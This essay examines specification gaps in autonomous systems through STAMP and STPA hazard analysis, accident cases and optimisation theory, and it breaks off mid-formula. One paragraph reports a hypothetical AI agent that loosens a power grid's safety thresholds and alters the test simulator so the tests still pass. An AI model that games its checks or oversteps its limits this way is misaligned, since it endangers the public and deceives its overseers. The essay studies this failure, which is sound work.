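# Specification gaps and unanticipated harms in autonomous systems, and hazard analysis with STAMP, STPA and CAST

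## Accidents in which nothing failed, and the model built to explain them

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm, so that they can change its design or operation before it does. This matters more when the system is autonomous, meaning that it acts for some time with nobody at the controls, because its safety then depends on what its designers foresaw. A human driver can brake for an obstacle that no manual mentions, but an automated controller does what its designers provided for.

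Designers write a specification to state what a system and each of its parts must and must not do. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) separates a specification's requirements, which come from the system's purpose, from its constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving that purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from bystanders is a constraint on how it makes them. A specification gap is a difference between the behaviour the specification demands and the behaviour people need.

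The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines three more terms. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a wrecked vehicle, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. Hazards are distinct from losses because engineers control only some of the causes of a loss. In a nuclear accident, the deaths are the loss and the release of radioactive material is the hazard. The plant's designers have some control over the release, but whether it kills people also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which they can do little about.

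A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, and analysts derive it by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must stay at least that far apart. A constraint can also limit the damage after a hazard occurs. For example, if two aircraft do come too close, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding. Inverting a hazard is mechanical, but it produces constraints only for hazards that someone has already written down.

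### Taking a system apart to see what can break

Most of the tools that safety engineers use are fifty to seventy years old, as Leveson notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces how each failure affects the rest of the system. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, using AND and OR gates to show which must occur together. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant and considers what would happen if a quantity deviated from its intended value, for instance if a pipe had no flow.

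According to Leveson and Thomas, all of these rely on breaking the system, or its behaviour over time, into pieces, studying the pieces separately, and combining the results. This works for some properties, such as weight, which can be found by adding up the weights of a machine's parts. It works for safety only if the pieces operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, are free of feedback loops and other indirect influences, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine one pair of pieces at a time. Calculating the probability of an accident also requires the failures to be random.

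Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical machinery engineers used to build. For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the tank bursts under pressure and fragments fly out. Engineers can interrupt this chain at any point, such as by using stronger metal or putting a barrier around the tank.

The idea of component failure fits software poorly. Software does not wear out or stop at random, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually done exactly what its programmers intended. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson criticizes fault trees that contain a box labeled "Software Fails". She argues that a program is a design without a physical form, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a design to fail.

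### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it turned for entry into the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and nobody heard from it again. The craft sent no data during its descent, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had to reconstruct the loss from designs, code and ground tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists seven plausible causes and settles on one, an early shutdown of the descent engines. The board could not confirm this without flight data but saw "little doubt" about it.

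Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the craft might tip over, and a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In ground tests, unfolding usually made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was therefore certain to register, and many in the tests lasted that long.

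The software did not respond immediately because it was not allowed to act on a touchdown until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. By then the sensors were reading correctly again, but the software had never erased the false touchdown it recorded earlier in the descent, so it cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. According to JPL's reconstruction, it fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

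The engineers who tested the legs had seen the false signals, but the people who designed the software did not know about them. A system-level requirement stated that use of the sensor data should not begin until the lander was 12 metres up, later changed to 40. This was partly to protect against false signals, but the requirement did not mention them. Engineers then left it out when they carried the system requirements over into the software requirements. They kept a neighbouring requirement to begin reading the sensors early, so that the load on the processor stayed constant. Testers check software against its stated requirements, so none of them tested for false signals. One full rehearsal of the leg deployment, with the landing code running, might still have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring,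 but nobody repeated the test.

Leveson argues that no component failed, since engineers define failure as not meeting requirements. The noise was normal for those sensors, and the software treated it as a landing because its designers had been told that such a signal meant a landing. She calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. JPL, however, finds that the logic meant to ignore early signals "was not properly implemented". The two verdicts differ mainly in which document they use as the standard. The software met its own requirements but not the system requirement, which its designers may never have seen in that form. It is therefore fair to say that nothing failed at the level of the parts, but that judgment depends on how the requirements were written as well as on how the parts behaved.

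Better parts would not have saved the lander, and having three sensors increased the risk. Any one of them could stop the engines with a false signal, and JPL thought it almost certain that at least one did.

Ten weeks before the landing, NASA had lost the lander's companion craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, and JPL responded by assembling more than fifty senior engineers to draw up a fault tree for the descent. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's account of how it had designed and tested the software satisfied the team, and the landing went ahead. Leveson and Thomas write that decomposition "cannot identify" causes of this sort, which is too strong, since this fault tree did name the dangerous event. The team did not find how the event could happen, which required working out what information about the lander the software would hold after the legs unfolded.

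### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative starts from the feedback loop engineers use to describe a thermostat or an autopilot. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state through sensors or reports. The controller needs a process model, a set of assumptions about the process, to choose its commands. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one. A human controller's process model is usually called a mental model. Leveson takes four conditions for any kind of control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain a model of it, and be able to find out its state.

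The Polar Lander fits this loop closely. The flight software was the controller, the descending craft was the process, engine shutdown was the command, and the leg sensors supplied the feedback. The process model stored a true-or-false value for whether each leg had touched the ground. That value became true at 1,500 metres and stayed true. Given that model, the command was correct. The engineers preparing NASA's next lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code that reset the value.

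People's process models can also be wrong, often because the feedback is poor. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators commanded a valve to change position and got a signal that it had, but the valve had not moved. The designers had wired the signal to show only that power had reached the valve.

When a system has two controllers, their two models must be kept consistent. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012, touching down softly in a crosswind. The weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the automation treated the aircraft as still airborne and blocked the thrust reversers, which is a sensible rule in flight. The pilots had the wrong model of the automation. They assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit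 a highway embankment.

Leveson's general model of accidents, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), builds on this loop. Its central claim is that losses come from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. Either nobody imposed the needed constraint, or the controls did not enforce it. Broken components are one of several reasons the controls may not enforce a constraint.

An accident at a chemical reactor in England illustrates a missing constraint. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when it had just added catalyst and had barely begun to increase the water flow. It sounded the alarm and left everything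 as it was, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. According to Leveson, the missing constraint was that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must always open the water valve first. The rule about faults was reasonable in itself, but it did not allow for a fault arriving between two steps that had to be completed together.

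The same loop describes the people above the machine. Managers control engineers, regulators control companies and legislatures control regulators, each with commands or rules going down and reports coming up. On the Polar Lander, JPL had agreed to reach the surface of Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. It relied on its own small team and the contractor's management, and its line managers had almost no view into the project. In STAMP's terms, those managers were controllers with very little feedback, and this explains the loss as much as the stored value does.

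If every cause of an accident counts as inadequate control, no accident could contradict STAMP. Leveson and Thomas in effect concede this when they call STAMP a set of assumptions about how accidents occur and present the older chain-of-failures model as a subset of it. The case for STAMP therefore has to rest on whether people who use it find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### STAMP, STPA and CAST

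STAMP is a model of why accidents happen, and analysts apply it through tools built on it. The two most widely used are System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). Analysts use STPA during design to find hazards, the unsafe commands that could cause them, and the reasons a controller might give those commands. They use CAST after an accident or near miss to find out why the existing controls did not prevent it.

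Leveson came to the subject by chance. In the first week of her first academic post, in a computer science department, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft telephoned to ask about "software safety" on a torpedo project, and she told him she knew nothing about it. By about 2000, as she recalls in the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she had become discouraged because engineers were carrying out their safety analyses diligently without much visible effect on accidents. She published STAMP in the journal *Safety Science* in April 2004. In the paper she acknowledges the influence of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term "system accident" for losses that arise from interactions, and the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had modelled risk management as a hierarchy running from government down to the physical process.

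*Engineering a Safer World* (copyright 2011, though most writers date it to 2012) set out the full theory along with STPA and CAST. The *STPA Handbook* followed in 2018 and a CAST handbook in 2019. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP, together with CAST, among four systems-based accident analysis methods widely used in the research literature. STPA has since spread through aviation, defence and the car industry, and international standards cover it, though Leveson reports that chemical and other process plants still mostly use HAZOP.

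## Why a harm missing from the specification goes unconstrained

In STPA, analysts derive every safety constraint by inverting a hazard, and they note beside each hazard which of the listed losses it could cause. Engineers turn the constraints into requirements for the software, the hardware and the people who run the system. Testers write their tests against those requirements. Whoever monitors the system in use uses the same documents to decide what to measure and when to raise an alarm.

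If nobody lists a harm, engineers have no hazard to invert into a constraint, and so nothing to test or monitor for. A constraint for a self-driving car might be to always keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write this as □ dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min, where the box means "at all times in the future". Engineers can test a car against the formula, watch for violations on the road, or try to prove that the software never violates it. None of these checks would show that the car tends to stop across the entrance to a fire station, because the formula only covers distance from obstacles.

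### The gap as a set

Let H be the set of all harmful behaviours, where a behaviour is a whole course of events, including what happens around the system. Let L be the set of behaviours that break at least one listed constraint. The specification permits everything outside L, so the harmful behaviours it permits are H minus L. This set is the part of the specification gap that matters for safety.

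Testing and proof can show that a system does nothing in L, the set of harms its specification lists, but people need to know that it does nothing in H, the set of all harms. Even a flawless proof about L does not rule out the harms in H that L omits. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to prove that the control system of an unmanned aircraft obeyed Britain's Rules of the Air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the team translated three passages into formal logic: how to turn when two aircraft approach head-on, which way to turn near an aerodrome, and when an aircraft needs permission to taxi. The proof did not cover the rest of the rules, and even for these three it depended on the translation matching the intended meaning and the mathematical model matching the real aircraft.

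A designer could close the gap by forbidding everything, but the system would then be useless. Every constraint that is too broad puts harmless behaviour into L and so reduces what the system can do. Nobody can compute H minus L directly, because that would require a full list of H. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a list, but they cannot identify the missing entries.

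### Four ways to miss a harm

Sometimes a harm is missing from the specification because nobody writing it valued what would be lost. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the rental cars would not start when the ferries docked, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A rental company has little reason to count a stoppage of the public ferries among its losses. Under STPA's definitions, a state that leads to no listed loss is not a hazard, so an analyst who thought of the ferries would have had to list the stoppage as a loss before listing its cause as a hazard.

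In other cases the loss is on the list but nobody has named the state that leads to it. The makers of the self-driving car would certainly list deaths, but they might not think of a blocked fire station as a way for their car to cause one. Engineers can also miss a hazard because they think of hazards as quantities crossing limits. Sogokon and colleagues mention oil drills, whose pipes can be damaged when the bit repeatedly sticks and comes free. Limits on speed and pressure may not prevent this, because the danger comes from the oscillation.

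A constraint on a named hazard still applies when the system reaches the hazardous state by an unforeseen route, so the behaviour lies inside L. The engineers who drew up the Mars Polar Lander's fault tree had named a premature touchdown signal but did not see how one could arise. Hitting a pedestrian was also a known hazard before an automated Uber test car killed one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In such cases people have stated what must not happen but have failed to prevent it. A monitor that measures the hazardous state itself can still detect it without any knowledge of the cause, though perhaps too late.

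Finally, people may foresee a harm and dismiss it as too unlikely, too expensive to prevent or already dealt with. As long as the harm stays on the list, its constraint exists, even if nobody enforces it. If they delete the harm from the list, it goes back into H minus L and is formally no different from a hazard nobody named. But the remedy here is to reopen a decision, and there may be a record of who made it and why.

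An unvalued loss and an unnamed hazardous state are the two omissions that have no constraint written for them from the outset, while a dismissed harm goes unconstrained only if somebody removes it from the list. An unlisted harm may still be prevented by luck, if a constraint written for another purpose forbids the same behaviour. Constraints that name no particular harm, such as a general speed limit, make this more likely.

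A coding fault is not a gap in this sense. The specification contains the constraint and the program violates it, so a good enough test against the specification will find the fault. Requirements that are written but wrong are harder to distinguish from omissions. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one had a poor shot, with no exception for tests. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

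Traffic law requires human drivers to take "reasonable care", which the company Mobileye replaced with precise rules that software can follow. According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics objected that the rules keep a car from being to blame for an accident, not from having one. A wrong requirement of this kind puts the boundary of L in the wrong place, so it too permits some harm. But it is a milder problem than an omission, because reviewers can read the requirement, disagree with it and probe the cases near the boundary.

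### How optimisation makes a gap worse

A thermostat with a gap in its specification does harm only if circumstances happen to lead it into that gap. Software that searches for the behaviour that scores best on an objective is more dangerous, because the search covers everything the specification permits. If some behaviour in the gap scores higher than all the acceptable ones, a good enough search will find it.

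*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical account of how harms left out of an objective go unconstrained. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, always keeping it in a possible state, and its score eventually reaches the maximum or converges to it. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

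Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. Its score would go up, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose the person's utility is √a + √b + √c, and nine units of a resource are divided so that a + b + c = 9. The best division is three units each, for a utility of 5.20. Now suppose the objective omits c, and the robot starts from a = b = 1 and c = 7 and raises a and b together.

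| a and b, each | c | Objective: √a + √b | True utility: √a + √b + √c | True utility with logarithms: ln a + ln b + ln c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 4.5 | approaches 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | falls without limit |

For the first half of the process, utility rises with the score, so the faulty objective looks like a good one. After that, the score keeps rising while utility falls to 4.24, below where it began. Square roots limit the damage, because losing all of c lowers utility by a finite amount, but with logarithms the damage has no limit, since ln c falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero. Logarithms better describe things people cannot do without, such as air or drinking water.

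In this example, adding a constraint recovers most of the lost utility, even though the objective is still incomplete. If someone adds the rule that c must never fall below 1, the robot stops at a = b = 4 and utility is 5.00. But the robot stops exactly at the limit, so any error in setting the limit directly affects the result. Writing the rule also requires someone to have thought of c.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when the damage can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually drive utility down to any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse is also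 true. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, usually make the condition hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they optimise only for the first two. Utility rises, levels off and then drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes, and in each case the users and designers together ended up worse off than at the start.

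The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that everything people value competes for the same resources. Many harms can be avoided using almost none of those resources. For example, a car can easily stay clear of a fire station, and an optimiser gains little by blocking it. The theorems also describe the end point of optimisation, and many systems stop optimising well before they reach it. The theorems show that a strong optimiser will use up whatever its objective omits if preserving it would lower the optimiser's score, but they do not show that every omission is ruinous.

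The same paper offers a partial remedy. If the person can see the state of the world and revise the objective at regular intervals, the robot can do good at every step, as long as it wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. In the table, the person would need to notice the decline in c around the third row.

Later work has made the problem look harder in some respects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the objective omits nothing but rewards one state incorrectly. This state is useful only as a step towards the real goal, but the objective gives it a twentieth of the real goal's reward. A system that goes on to the real goal must then spend a very long time somewhere unrewarding, so it gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

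Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable system to pursue. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. Their lower bound on this information, in bits, is the product of two numbers. The first grows as safe outcomes get rarer, and roughly measures the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome it was told to aim for. The bound includes 1/p because a particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

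Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI agent that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Much depends on the terabyte estimate. Suppose the system must achieve a value of 0.5 to count as safe, and optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. The first number in the product is then only 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is about 290 megabytes, far less than the data developers use to train a large model. The conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The basic theorem also assumes that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that groups outcomes of equal value, and argue that the requirement can remain very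 large.

Marklund and colleagues' example of such a failure is persuasive even without the theorem. An agent maintains a power grid's software and is scored on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Anyone who had thought of this could have forbidden it, and Marklund and colleagues say the same of every individual failure. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance, so H minus L is never empty.

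They also find that capability makes the gap dangerous. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe because serious damage takes skill. They prove that, under mild conditions, if designers sufficiently limit how hard the system optimises, even an objective containing very little information can leave people better off than an untrained system would.

### Whether the missing harms could have been foreseen

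The British sociologist Barry Turner gave reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far, that some harms will stay off the list however careful the designers are. In the 1970s he studied official inquiries into disasters and concluded that there had usually been warnings. The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes his theory that a disaster has an "incubation period", often lasting years, when events that conflict with accepted beliefs about the danger build up unnoticed. People overlook these events because their beliefs are rigid or a more obvious problem has their attention. They also disregard complaints from outsiders, lose information in complicated organisations, let safety rules go out of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst.

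Turner also observed that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise. The losses that a specification leaves out as unvalued often matter to people who had no say in writing it. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, adds that people often knew the cause of a disaster beforehand and did little or nothing about it.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) argues that some accidents had no warnings that anyone could have recognised. Downer calls these epistemic accidents. They happen because a technical assumption turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to believe it. Engineers cannot reproduce the whole world in a test, so they use the theories they are trying to check to choose which conditions to include. Until the accident, they cannot distinguish the false assumption from the true ones. An epistemic accident reveals that engineers were mistaken about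 how something works, whereas in the system accidents described by Charles Perrow, small and familiar faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about five and a half metres of the upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land. To guard against this kind of failure, Boeing had used straps to divide the metal skin into small panels, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and open a flap that let the air out safely. The design could withstand a crack of 40 inches, about a metre. Engineers tested it by driving blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. They also pressurised another section 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack.

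But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt air had got into badly glued joints between its aluminium sheets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets and suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. Downer thinks it was reasonable to believe the straps would work, although the belief proved false, and concludes that the accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable.

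The official record doesn't fit that conclusion well. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the American aviation regulator's account of the accident, operators first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970. Boeing abandoned the design in 1972 and told airlines to inspect the joints for corrosion and, from 1974, for cracks. In 1987 the FAA made some of the inspections compulsory, but only for one pair of joints. The joint that failed was not in that pair, though Boeing had recommended inspecting it.

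The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, later wrote to Aloha that the airline had had enough information to find and repair the damage (NTSB, 1989). Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. A passenger boarding Flight 243 also noticed a crack in the fuselage but did not mention it to the crew.

Downer and Turner are each right about part of this. Engineers were surprised that small cracks could join so fast and make the straps ineffective. The FAA notes that tests and the fleet's history had seemed to confirm the straps would work, and that people widely knew about the joints' problems but did not fully understand what they implied. Yet the airline could have prevented the accident without understanding any of this, by repairing joints that everyone knew were deteriorating. Boeing's designers had also named sudden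 rupture of the fuselage as something to prevent, so the harm was not missing from the list. Flight 243 reached a named hazard by an unforeseen route, and some warnings were dismissed along the way.

Downer expects disagreement about the case but says the argument does not depend on it. If some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, then some accidents of this kind must occur. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how many such accidents there are. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable failures in organisations.

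The evidence for Turner's view has the opposite weakness because inquiries examine systems that failed and, as Perrow objected, leave out systems with the same features that did not fail. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar signs on almost every 737 that Aloha owned, and those aircraft had kept flying. A sign present on nearly every aircraft is a poor guide to which one will fail, though in this case it was reason enough to repair them all. Turner recognized this problem. He warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight and thought there were limits to anyone's ability to prevent disaster.

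The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Downer's example suggests. Designers could find many of the missing harms by searching harder, listening to outsiders and following up reports of trouble. They could not find others, and they cannot tell in advance how many of those remain. Downer expects more of them in novel designs, where engineers have little experience to draw on, and expects the same accident to happen again until someone works out the cause. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet, one of the first jet airliners, over the Mediterranean. The wreckage was under water and investigators could not tell what had happened, so Comets kept flying. A second broke up within four months. After that accident, investigators finally raised enough of the wreckage to learn that the corners of the square windows had concentrated the stress and started the cracks.

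## Constraints that do not name the harm

A general speed limit prevents accidents that the people who set it never imagined. Designers of autonomous systems can similarly rule out many harms without listing each one, by restricting something broad about the system's behaviour, such as how close it comes to other things or how much it changes its surroundings. If such rules prevented enough harms, an incomplete list would matter much less.

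Engineers and machine-learning researchers have developed several constraints that do not name the harm they are meant to prevent. Some keep a vehicle at a distance from whatever is around it, or stop it when it meets something it cannot handle. Others penalise a system for changing more than its task requires, or make it treat its objective as less certain.

### Keeping a safe distance

A car that follows the rule "keep clear of every object on the road" does not have to identify the objects. It will avoid a moose or a fallen wardrobe even if no designer thought of either. Engineers use the term "safety envelope" for the set of states that such a rule allows.

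Mobileye's precise version of "reasonable care" is an envelope of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as less a way of driving than a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check. The simplest condition is the following distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, imagine that the front car brakes as hard as it can at the moment the rear car is speeding up. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes to a stop. It avoids a collision if the gap at the start was at least

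d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

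Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, may accelerate at 0.3g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and can brake at 0.6g. The front car can brake at 1g. The first three terms are 12.5, 0.4 and 59.5 metres. Subtracting the fourth, 31.9 metres, gives a safe gap of 40.5 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as prescribed whenever the gap becomes unsafe, never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than a rate b_f, and that the rear car can always brake at a rate b_r. But a car hemmed in on a highway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it, and it can avoid being hemmed in only by staying off the road.

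The parameter values determine how much the rule protects and how much it restricts traffic. Nobody in the rear car knows how hard the front car can brake. Setting b_f to infinity covers every possibility, including a front car that stops dead, but in the example it raises the required gap to 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

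*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when the assumptions are wrong. The front car might hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. The rear car's brakes might be wet or overheated, or its tyres might be on ice while the car ahead is on a cleared track. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 0.05g, the safe gap in the example rises from 40.5 to 695 metres. The tabulated safe gaps for this speed range from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on braking conditions, so no single gap is both safe on ice and tolerable on a dry road.

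Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car partway through the manoeuvre, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof assumed that the rear car had weaker brakes. They added a second formula for this case.

To deal with changing conditions, they propose dividing a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, into small regions such as icy hills and flat dry roads. Engineers can then prove safety within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, similarly used an AI model to identify road conditions from camera images. They simulated a car following another that brakes hard to a stop. On snow, a controller whose envelope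 assumed a dry road succeeded in half its runs, while one that updated its envelope from the images succeeded in all of them. The fixed envelope usually left enough room to stop behind the other car. It failed because the car braked and steered too hard for the snow and slid out of its lane.

The image model could describe the road surface only as dry, wet or snowy, the surfaces in the simulation. Black ice and spilled oil would each need a new category, so adapting the envelope still requires someone to list road conditions, even if nobody has to list the harms.

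A perfect envelope would still restrict only distance. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes an incident on 6 November 2026, when the California Highway Patrol was holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. A driverless Waymo taxi edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and officers closed it. A car could drive through such an opening while keeping a safe distance on every side. The danger is to the people working on the road beyond it, and the distance rule would not apply until the car was near them.

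### Stopping when in doubt

Some situations will fall outside any description of where a vehicle is meant to operate. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, point out that "literally anything physically possible can happen", such as a cyclist riding on a highway where cycling is illegal. The driver of a conventional car deals with such situations, but a highly automated car has to do so itself, usually by falling back to a state that its designers consider safe, which generally means stopping or pulling over.

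A fallback starts when there is a sign of trouble, such as a failed sensor, a scene the software cannot interpret or a departure from the operational design domain. The software then works out how to stop the vehicle. It can do this without identifying what has gone wrong, so in principle the fallback covers any harm that a stationary vehicle would not cause.

A fallback protects a system only from situations the system can detect as abnormal, and a dangerous situation may look normal. The Mars Polar Lander's software could not detect that anything was wrong, because a false touchdown signal looked exactly like a real one.

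The other weakness is the assumption that stopping is safe. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes cars physically obstructing emergency services. Such a car may have stopped for any of several reasons, but a fallback stop would also leave it in the way.

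Stationary cars also cause more ordinary trouble. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before she called the police.

Pulling over can be worse than staying put. In 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along the road as it pulled over after a collision. Koopman and colleagues note that a car on a steep icy hill may slide even with its brakes on. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. The English chemical reactor overheated because its fallback was to leave everything as it was.

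Designers can add exceptions so that a car does not stop on a railway crossing, across the entrance to a fire station or with someone underneath it. Each exception names a hazard. The list of bad places and times to stop is probably much shorter than the list of everything that can go wrong on a road, which helps, but designers can still leave things off it.

Software has an equivalent. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) argues that language-model agents are safer if they can quit a risky task. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The evaluation scores safety and helpfulness separately, because an agent that always quits would do no damage and no work. Quitting partway can also do damage, for instance if an agent has deleted the old copy of a file and not yet saved the new one.

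### Penalising side effects

A more general approach is to discourage a system from changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers developed the main versions in 2018 and 2019 for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that would walk around a vase in its path but would still break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

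total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

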